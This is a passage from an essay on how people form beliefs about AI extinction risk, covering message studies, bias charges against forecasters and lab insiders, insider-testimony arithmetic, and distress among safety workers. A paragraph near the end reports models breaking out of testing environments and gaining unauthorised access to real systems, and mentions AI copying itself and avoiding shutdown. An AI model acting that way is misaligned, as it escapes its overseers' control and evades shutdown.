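Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use the theory in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to explain why warnings that AI could cause human extinction have not produced a mass movement. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then triggers their defences against thoughts of death, so most people dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it. Their other two explanations are that people underestimate exponential growth and that AI takeover is too remote from anyone's experience.

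One study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth.

This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but it doesn't test whether they avoid thoughts of death. Some theme had to rank last, even if every message moved people. Nobody measured fear, thoughts of death or belief in the danger, so a low score could mean either that people found a message implausible or that they couldn't bear to think about it.

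The other themes give some reason to doubt this explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten people's lives, but messages about them did moderately well. In focus groups on the children theme, participants repeatedly mentioned two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, so the subject of death didn't stop them from engaging. A terror management theorist could reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own, but the simpler explanation is that people respond to dangers they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to messages about AI.

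*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings about extinction change beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. In both experiments that used a five-point scale, people who read about catastrophic risks rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher than people who read no headlines. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale.

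These ratings rose by a quarter of a point, whereas they should have fallen if reminders of extinction mostly produced denial. But the rise was small, people answered soon after reading, and the headlines may not have made anyone think about their own death. Participants still saw catastrophe as much less likely than immediate harms such as misinformation.

### The Harvard event

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, the audience's mean estimate, which assumed that AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but people answered by choosing one of seven bands, so the median had to move by a whole band or not at all. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

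The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour of conversation about something else. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

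Newcomers moved furthest towards the message and gained the most confidence in their answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically reject a message about their own extinction, because newcomers should have had the strongest reaction against it. However, anyone who can't bear to think about death would probably have stayed away from a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The responses therefore come from willing listeners and can't be used to estimate how many people would refuse to listen.

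It also doesn't show that fear changed anyone's mind, because Kestin and Soares did not measure emotion, and people who hear a new argument may simply find it convincing. Such arguments seem to change people's views less when they already know the subject. No expert at Harvard gave a higher estimate afterwards, and in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read material on AI safety became only slightly more concerned, a change that could have been due to chance. Experts may have heard the arguments before, or have a position to defend.

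### When threat leads to alarm and when to denial

The table compares the main studies, including two from research on wishful thinking.

| Threat | How clear the evidence was | What people could do | When the harm might come | Effect on beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism, with fear or anger | Unclear | Take some precautions | Within a year | Higher estimates with fear than with anger |
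| Giving a speech | Clear statistics, on other dangers | Nothing about the speech | The same day | More learning from bad news |
| Electric shock | Often unclear | Nothing | Within seconds | Danger seemed less likely |
| Return to work in a pandemic | Unclear | Take precautions, but not stay home | On a set date | Work seemed safer |
| Headlines about AI catastrophe | Unclear | Very little | Unknown | Slightly more concern |
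| Talk about AI extinction | Unclear | Very little | Unknown | Higher estimates, mainly among newcomers |

Unclear evidence occurs with both alarm and denial, so it doesn't determine which one results. It probably just makes either one easier. The shock experiments support this, because wishful thinking was strongest when the patterns were hardest to read.

Differences in control don't fully explain these results either. Frightened people feel little control and expect the worst, but the workers had no choice about going back and became more optimistic. One possible explanation is that alarm is useful to people who can still avoid a danger, while people who can't avoid it gain only comfort from what they believe. Someone afraid of terrorism could travel less or check their post. This explanation doesn't fit the responses to warnings about AI well, since most people can do very little about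 AI but their concern still rose.

The workers grew more optimistic when their return date was closer, so the timing of the harm may matter. But people who lived near the World Trade Center were more pessimistic about terrorism, so closeness in space seems to have a different effect from closeness in time.

The results fit best with a distinction between hearing about a danger and living with it. The anthrax warning, the headlines and the talk gave people something vivid or new to think about, and their estimates were higher afterwards. The workers and the people facing shocks already knew about the danger and had to live with it, and they interpreted unclear evidence as reassuring. But this distinction comes from comparing a few very different studies after the fact, so it's a hypothesis that still needs testing.

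If it is right, people's estimates of AI risk should rise when they first hear a vivid account of the danger, then gradually fall as they get used to the idea, unless new evidence arrives. Nobody has checked whether the Harvard audience's estimates lasted a week.

Lerner's research suggests that people angry at AI companies will think catastrophe less likely than people frightened of AI, even if both groups have seen the same evidence. Campaigners who blame greedy executives might therefore win support for regulation while making extinction seem less likely, though this too is untested.

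People's estimates of their own risk and of other people's should differ little for extinction but could differ a lot for job loss. Trippenbach and colleagues cite one poll in which 71% of Americans worried that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and another in which only 32% of workers expected fewer opportunities for themselves. The difference resembles the pattern after the 2001 attacks, but the comparison is only suggestive because the polls asked different questions.

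These studies cannot show whether fear would make estimates of AI risk more accurate. Fear made Americans' estimates of terrorism risk less accurate because it raised estimates that were already far too high. In a group that ignores bad news, the same fear might correct estimates that are too low. Which of these applies to AI depends on how large the risk is, which people disagree about.

A better experiment on alarm and denial would be fairly easy to run. The organisers of an oversubscribed talk on AI risk could choose the audience by lottery and ask some attendees to think about their own death from AI. They could then survey everyone who applied, that evening and again a month later. Terror management theory predicts that the people who thought about their own death would become more dismissive of the risk than the rest of the audience. Loewenstein's account predicts that they would give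 higher estimates of it at first, and that the difference would shrink as the image faded.

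## Charges of bias in the AI dispute, and how to weigh them

People who disagree about AI risk often attribute each other's views to self-interest. These charges are easy to make because almost everyone in the dispute stands to gain something.

### Who accuses whom

Critics say that people who warn about AI gain meaning, status and a community from doing so. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that his friends outside the leading labs agree that people inside them, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy", which he thinks distorts their view of technical progress. The science writer Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says warnings that AI could kill everyone flatter the people who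 build it.

Some people accuse themselves of bias. One mathematician who had considered working on AI safety already had enjoyable work that paid well and impressed the public. The only thing the mathematician still wanted was cosmic significance, which a career spent saving the universe from lifelessness would provide. The mathematician decided that this wish, along with some other errors, had made the danger seem more real than it was.

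The usual charge against people who build AI is that they want wealth, a career or a longer life. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive, and that it can help people justify pushing ahead.

Some accuse people who dismiss the danger of protecting their peace of mind. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, suggest that most people reject warnings of extinction as a defence against thoughts of death. Others suspect a financial motive. The campaigner Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from around the time of Coxon's resignation and traced many attacks on AI safety advocates to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Some of the most active accounts had no known ties to the industry. Johnston looked for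 accounts that were spreading the attacks, so his analysis identifies the loudest accounts but can't show how many sceptics have a financial interest.

Charges of bias can fit any view equally well. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see AI companies' talk of extinction as a way for the companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Some accounts in Johnston's analysis accused people who warn about AI of promoting a left-wing or globalist agenda, or of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A single warning is unlikely to have all these motives behind it. If Coxon had said AI was safe, critics could have attributed that to his shares.

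A motive also doesn't show that a view is false. If someone would warn about AI whatever the evidence, a listener learns nothing from the warning, but that is no reason to think AI is safe. The person's arguments may still be good, and anyone can check them without knowing the motive. A charge of bias becomes useful when it leads to a prediction that could prove wrong. Researchers have tested such a prediction from the charge about longer life.

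### Do forecasters expect AI in time to save them?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each expected it around the year they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

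In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. They could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false because only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Chance could produce a similar figure, since a ten-year window would catch 20% of predictions spread evenly from 25 years before the predictor's death to 25 years after it.

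Comparing people of different ages is a better test. If the law were true, a 30-year-old with 50 years to live would expect AI in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old with 15 years to live would expect it in about 15, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the same data, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace, respondents with more years in the field gave slightly later dates, if anything. This is also evidence against the law, although experience is only a rough guide to age.

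These results count against wishful thinking about when AI will arrive, but they don't address how dangerous it will be. A developer who longs to escape death could predict an unremarkable date and still be too optimistic about safety. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life. The law might still hold for technologies that would, such as copying minds into computers.

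A second suspicion is that experts always place AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Such a bias would come from a position stake. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of 62 expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that non-experts' predictions looked almost identical, which suggested that the experts had no special knowledge.

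That comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column as showing who was an expert, when it recorded how each person reached a prediction. Some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong later compared people by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

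*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that the evidence for this pattern comes from a limited dataset. A 2023 survey does fit it, since the median researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2047, 24 years later. But a preference for that range needn't come from career interests, because people may just find 20 years a natural guess for something that seems possible but not close. Coxon's warning doesn't fit the pattern, because it concerns the end of this decade, when he will be in his early thirties. However, he said only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, so survival would not prove him wrong.

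Selection may also explain why AGI researchers expect AGI sooner, since people who think it is close have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that field. But AGI researchers may also be right, because they know more about the subject, and the data can't show which explanation is correct.

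### What surveys of disagreement can show

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared how different professions see the danger of AI. Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and tend to think warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see future AI systems as agents that could develop drives of their own and resist control. The table gives the average answers to three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

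| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

People in industry and academics gave similar answers, and people in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. If money were the main reason for dismissing the danger, the two groups should have answered very differently, because academics are less likely to hold shares in AI companies. The safety researchers did answer differently from both groups, which could be because of their knowledge, their position stake or the beliefs that led them to choose the field.

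The sample is too small to decide between these. The published averages and percentages imply that only seven or eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme Field belonged to. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied.

Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. He infers that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. But concern could instead affect familiarity, since people who think a danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it, and people who dread it may prefer not to. Field's figures on familiarity are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such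 as self-preservation. A table in the paper implies that at least 37% knew a little about it.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments rather than the people making them. They used AI models to break down statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and supporting premises. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones to find where each pair of arguments first diverged.

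About 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain the damage done by bad ones. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of p(doom) are among the furthest apart, both treat extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how gradually it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

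This makes it less likely that optimists simply care less about human survival. It doesn't show that their reasoning is unbiased, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. People can most easily reach the answer they want where the evidence is unclear, and it is much less clear for causes and forecasts than for present facts. So wishful thinking could produce the same pattern of disagreement as honest differences in theory. Podcast guests also choose their words for an audience, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that convinced them.

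### The share sale

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders were each worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. They say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth a combined $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

The pledge weakens the charge of greed less than it might seem to. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can withdraw it and that its value depends on the share price. A founder who keeps the pledge will still have about $4 billion. The other $16 billion will go to causes the founder cares about, and someone who hopes to relieve poverty with it has an unselfish reason to want the company to succeed. That reason is easier to be proud of than greed, but it could bias a person's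 judgement just as much.

Charities now have a stake as well. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites a rough estimate that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so organisations that hope for donations have a reason to want the share price to stay high until then. Critics of AI companies may not be independent of this money either. Goertzel notes that Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of effective altruism, was an early investor in Anthropic.

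### What costly dissent shows

Money gives insiders a reason to keep quiet, so people pay attention when one of them gives it up. Coxon gave it up when he resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

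Amodei's reply suggests that he mostly agrees with Hubinger's warning, so Hubinger risked less by giving it than an employee who expected to be fired. This makes his statement weaker evidence of his sincerity. His admission that there is no plan is still awkward for Anthropic, and he is well placed to know because he leads the work. The admission is therefore better evidence than his estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10%, which depends on many things that nobody at Anthropic can observe.

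Daniel Kokotajlo faced a clearer financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the *New York Times* reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. His refusal is still just as convincing, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision.

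A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but people can give up a great deal for a false belief. Lambert thinks that Coxon was sincere but that lab staff are out of touch. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

Goertzel, who has long worked on building AGI, argues that Coxon already believed AI was very dangerous before he joined a lab. Coxon had been a fellow at a London college for people who want to change politics, and he reportedly received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation linked to effective altruism, though Goertzel admits that the exact amount is "online gossip". If Goertzel is right, Coxon didn't come to fear AI because of what he saw at work, so his resignation is weaker evidence of what goes on there. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to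 race would make it do so later.

### How much to discount an insider

Outsiders can take an insider's interests into account without ignoring what the insider says. Suppose an insider will call an AI system safe 98% of the time if it is safe, and 60% of the time if it is dangerous, because of shares, loyalty or wishful thinking.

The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in the other, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For "safe", the ratio is 98% divided by 60%, or about 1.6. For "dangerous", it is 40% divided by 2%, or 20. The insider's interest therefore makes a warning much stronger evidence than a reassurance. An outsider who thought there was a 20% chance that the system was dangerous should lower that to 13% after a reassurance, but raise it to 83% after a warning.

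The second result depends heavily on the 2% chance that this insider would warn people about a safe system. Someone who feared AI before taking the job, as Goertzel says Coxon did, might be much more likely to give such a warning. The table shows the effect on an outsider who starts at 20%.

| Insider | Warns if the system is safe | Warns if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Outsider's estimate after a warning |
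| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has an interest in calling it safe | 2% | 40% | 20 | 83% |
| The same interest, but more easily alarmed | 10% | 40% | 4 | 50% |
| Already convinced of the danger | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 31% |

A warning from someone who was already convinced of the danger tells outsiders about as little as a reassurance from someone with shares. They learn more from a reassurance by the first person or a warning by the second. If the convinced insider in the last row called the system safe, the ratio would be 50% divided by 10%, or 5 in favour of safety. Outsiders therefore learn most from people who say the opposite of what their interests and earlier views would predict. Miller, who needs AI for his recovery and still expects it to cause a catastrophe, is an example, although he isn't an insider.

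Reassurances from several insiders also add up more slowly than they seem to, because colleagues share employers, evidence and arguments. If ten insiders independently called the system safe, their combined ratio would be about 135 (the unrounded value of 1.6, raised to the tenth power), and the outsider's estimate would fall from 20% to 0.2%. But if all ten would be wrong for the same reason, the other nine add almost nothing to the first. The same is true of warnings from people in the same social circle.

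Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused make silence less informative. Suppose such an agreement stops three-quarters of the people who would otherwise speak out. The chance of a warning falls from 2% to 0.5% if the system is safe, and from 40% to 10% if it is dangerous. A warning is still 20 times as likely if the system is dangerous, but silence is now only 1.1 times as likely if it is safe. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 18%. An AI company that wants outsiders to find its employees' silence reassuring should let them speak freely.

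### Who resigns and who gets heard

The calculation so far assumes that the outsider picked the insider in advance. In practice, outsiders usually hear from whoever decides to speak, and large companies have many people who might. The next table uses the first insider's figures to show the chance that at least one person gives a warning, assuming that everyone decides independently.

| Number of insiders | At least one warning if the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
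| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 18% | 99% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 87% | Nearly 100% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1.0 |

At a company with 1,000 such insiders, somebody would almost certainly warn the public whether or not the system was dangerous. One person resigning in alarm is therefore very weak evidence of danger by itself. The number of insiders who agree is much more informative, because about 20 would give a warning if the system were safe and about 400 if it were dangerous.

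By this standard, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than the attention to it suggests. According to paddo, his posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as the resignation of Jan Leike, a safety leader who left OpenAI in 2024, but nothing suggests that Coxon had that much more evidence. Lambert attributes the response partly to rising concern about AI and partly to the fact that fear attracts attention. He also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive newspaper story beforehand, but doubts that anyone expected so many people to read it.

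His colleagues' views are more informative. Johnston reports that in July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of AI labs endorsed developing ways to pace frontier AI. That is too many people to dismiss as a few eccentrics. But supporting slower development is a much milder position than expecting extinction, and each person risks little by signing a statement with many others.

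Selection affects the other side too. Employees who think the work is safe have no reason to resign in protest, and a post saying that everything is fine would attract few readers. People who become alarmed may leave, which makes the remaining staff more confident on average even if none of them changes their mind. A survey of current employees would then understate the concern among everyone who had seen the evidence, while resignation letters would greatly overstate it. The best estimate would come from an anonymous survey of everyone who had worked at a company, including those who left for reasons unrelated to safety.

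### Disclosure

The simplest remedy for conflicts of interest is to make people disclose them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned money if the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high.

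Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when participants didn't know about this interest, and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with worse estimates. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount the advice. Advisers may also feel that listeners who have had fair warning can look after themselves.

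The experiment is simpler than the AI dispute because everyone knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high figure, whereas it's often unclear which answer benefits someone at an AI company. A listener who learns that Hubinger owns shares in Anthropic doesn't know whether to adjust his estimate up or down. AI experts also have reputations and give advice more than once, which might restrain them.

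Disclosure is still better than concealment, because anyone using likelihood ratios needs to know a witness's interests. It would be more useful if it covered people's earlier views as well as their money. Coxon's shares were public knowledge within a day, but his beliefs before he joined a lab matter at least as much for interpreting his warning. People who accuse others of bias should make disclosures too. Johnston says the accusation made in attacks on AI safety groups "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

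### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 22 people. About two months of discussion moved the concerned group's median risk estimate only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues observe that the results are consistent with their own study's finding that the two sides differ mainly over causes and forecasts, not morals.

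The lack of agreement does not show that motives were to blame. The participants began with very different estimates, which can keep even unbiased people from agreeing. They also disagreed about how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

When the institute asked about the next thousand years instead of this century, the sceptics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at about 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. This is some evidence against the charge that sceptics can't face the danger, since they were clearly able to imagine a catastrophe and give it a substantial probability. A critic could reply that the sceptics can accept this risk and keep their peace of mind, because a disaster several centuries away doesn't threaten their own lives. To test that reply, researchers would need to check whether the same people become more reluctant to accept bad news as the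 predicted date gets closer.

The exercise also produced a more practical way to detect bias. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator reporting that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each person estimated how their view of the risk would change if the event happened. Even the best of these questions accounted for only a small part of the disagreement, but the answers are on record. If such an event happens and a sceptic's estimate doesn't rise as they said it would, or if none happens before 2030 and a concerned person's estimate doesn't fall, others will have reason to suspect motivated reasoning without having to guess what that person wants.

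People can do the same without an institute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A pessimist can call this an early sign of losing control, and an optimist can point out that the companies noticed and responded. An observer can't tell whether either is reading the evidence to fit an existing view unless the two of them wrote down beforehand how they would interpret such an incident.

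## What people who feel endangered by AI report

Charges of bias usually rest on guesses about what other people feel. Some people who are afraid of AI have described their fear, and therapists and survey researchers have started asking about it. These reports give some idea of whether the fear leads people to believe in the danger or results from that belief.

### Believing it without feeling it

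In a published conversation from 2023, Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov compare how they came to fear AI. Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. Meindertsma had thought about the danger for about seven years, but it didn't feel real until he saw OpenAI's GPT-4 and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life. He then cried every few days for about two months. He compares this to the grief of people with a fatal diagnosis, who often deny it at first.

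Ivanov became afraid more quickly. In 2022 a Google engineer published a conversation with the company's LaMDA model and said the model was conscious. After reading it, Ivanov wondered how long people would be able to control such systems, and he began to have panic attacks. He still has no mental picture of how AI would kill everyone. He compares this to living in Russia in the last days before the invasion of Ukraine, when he understood that a war was possible but didn't feel it. When the war began, the shock was one of the strongest emotions of his life.

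Both accounts fit Loewenstein's view that the dread people feel depends much more on how vivid a danger is than on how probable it is. Meindertsma had accepted the argument for years before he could imagine the danger affecting him. But GPT-4 was also new evidence that AI was advancing quickly, so he may have had good reason to raise his estimate of the risk then.

Polls suggest that many people believe AI could destroy humanity but don't feel anxious about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought this outcome at least somewhat likely. Yet KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), an article written for the therapy company Thriveworks, reports that only one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, and their worries can include jobs and privacy. If both figures are right, at least 28% of Americans think AI is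 at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity but aren't anxious about it, which is more than half of those who think so. The polls asked different people different questions, so the true share could be lower.

Meindertsma suspects that AI safety attracts people who can think about horrible possibilities without feeling bad. He thinks this helps them reach an uncomfortable conclusion but also keeps them from taking it to heart. If he is right, outsiders can't infer from an expert's calm that the expert thinks AI is safe.

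### Grief, loneliness and excitement

In *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse*, Mahajan (2025) describes a similar grief from a student's point of view. For many months, Mahajan would cry at the sight of a leaf, a building or a light, because the world that contained them might end. The crying has mostly stopped, but Mahajan still mourns, and wonders whether a young cousin will get to finish high school. To Mahajan, everything feels hopeless, because one person's effect on the risk "almost certainly will round down to zero", and urgent, because there may be no later chance to try. Mahajan has stopped going to lectures and works until too tired to put a sentence together.

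Readers of different ages replied. A 15-year-old asked whether to study for exams that might not matter in five years. An engineer in their fifties was fatalistic about their own death but heartbroken for their children. Another reader, also about to turn 20, felt more thrilled than afraid. One in their mid-thirties thought the mood was partly what being 20 had always felt like. That is a fair point, because many 20-year-olds who have never heard of AI risk are lonely and unsure of their future. When asked about the loneliness, Mahajan said it was partly due to things unrelated to AI.

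One reply came from an AI safety researcher aged 24, who had read an essay by Yudkowsky at 21 and then spent nearly a year burned out and crying at night. The researcher is now much calmer and calls fear "a transitional state", but doesn't dismiss the risk. Meindertsma, too, took the risk seriously without being afraid, in the years before his fear began.

Loss of purpose comes up in therapy too. One psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has published cases with invented names and altered details. In one case, Alex, an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing, believes that AI will either destroy humanity or cure ageing. He decides his job is pointless and quits, and he sometimes wonders whether to bother flossing. His conclusion follows only if he is nearly certain that one of the two outcomes will happen soon. A one-in-three chance that neither will would still give him reason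 to do his job and look after his teeth.

Several of the cases involve isolation. Chang, a researcher at an AI lab, constantly checks what people are saying about AI on Twitter, but nobody around him shares his concern. When he explains it at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are only mildly curious. Bella sees a therapist who treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her. Ivanov had similar conversations himself. Acquaintances in the tech industry told him that talk of extinction was fearmongering, and his mother said she wanted to believe he was wrong.

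Isolation can affect what people believe as well as how they feel. Francesca, a computer scientist in another of the cases, still finds the arguments for extinction risk sound but sometimes doubts them because colleagues think people who worry about AI are odd. Someone whose only sympathetic friends are fellow believers could feel pressure to keep believing. Either way, the person has a position stake in the question.

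Some of the feelings are pleasant. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that help the world, remembers a "high" when she first became convinced that humanity faced huge, neglected dangers. Therapists told her this was common. In 2026 she interviewed Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website. He thinks people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, which can also give them a purpose and a community. So a frightening belief can be rewarding to hold, and people may adopt it without strong evidence.

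### How common the distress is

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on extinction risks, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list, and 52% of respondents said these difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

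On an online forum, one commenter compared the results with figures for early-career academics that an AI model had gathered from several studies. The table shows both sets.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing one isn't good enough) | 60% | 42% have such thoughts frequently |
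| Burnout | 59% | – |
| Guilt | 56% | – |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 39% or 17% have symptoms of a disorder, depending on the study |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% or 24% have symptoms of a disorder, depending on the study |
| Fear of death | 22% | – |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% considered leaving over their mental health |

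Fear of death was much less common than trouble switching off, but the survey doesn't show how common it is among people who work on AI. If half the respondents worked on AI and nobody else feared death, the rate among those who did work on AI would be 44%, twice the overall rate. The forum post that prompted the comparison described the respondents as AI safety workers. The survey also missed people whose distress had driven them out of the field, but those who were struggling may have been more willing to answer.

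The commenter thought the similarity to academia suggested that the strain could come from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, even if people in AI safety may like to think they suffer because their work is so important. Another commenter replied that academics suffer from low pay and a surplus of PhDs, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be distressing them, most obviously the subject they work on.

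But jobs in AI safety are often insecure too. The first commenter responded by citing estimates that AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while research fellowships, many of them short or part-time, would offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026. One leading programme now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. The comparison with academia therefore can't separate the strain of thinking about extinction from the strain of looking for the next job. A better comparison would be between people in similar jobs who give very different estimates of AI risk.

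Interviews in Australia and New Zealand also suggest that working conditions affect how people feel. An organiser there spoke to 35 people in technical and policy work on AI safety, for about an hour each, and found "a tinge of sadness" in many of the conversations. The organiser then looked into shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, partly to improve people's wellbeing, which an office could do by giving them company even though it wouldn't reduce the danger from AI.

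Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that AI fears had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients who don't work in tech (quoted in Coleman, 2026, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*). Jacob Coxon told the BBC in September 2026 that people building AI inside the labs were "genuinely frightened".

Teenagers seem to worry more about AI making them useless than about AI killing them. Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, write that some feel inadequate when AI outdoes their best work and ask why they should learn a skill. Their article is a commentary with no new data, and they say large studies are still scarce.

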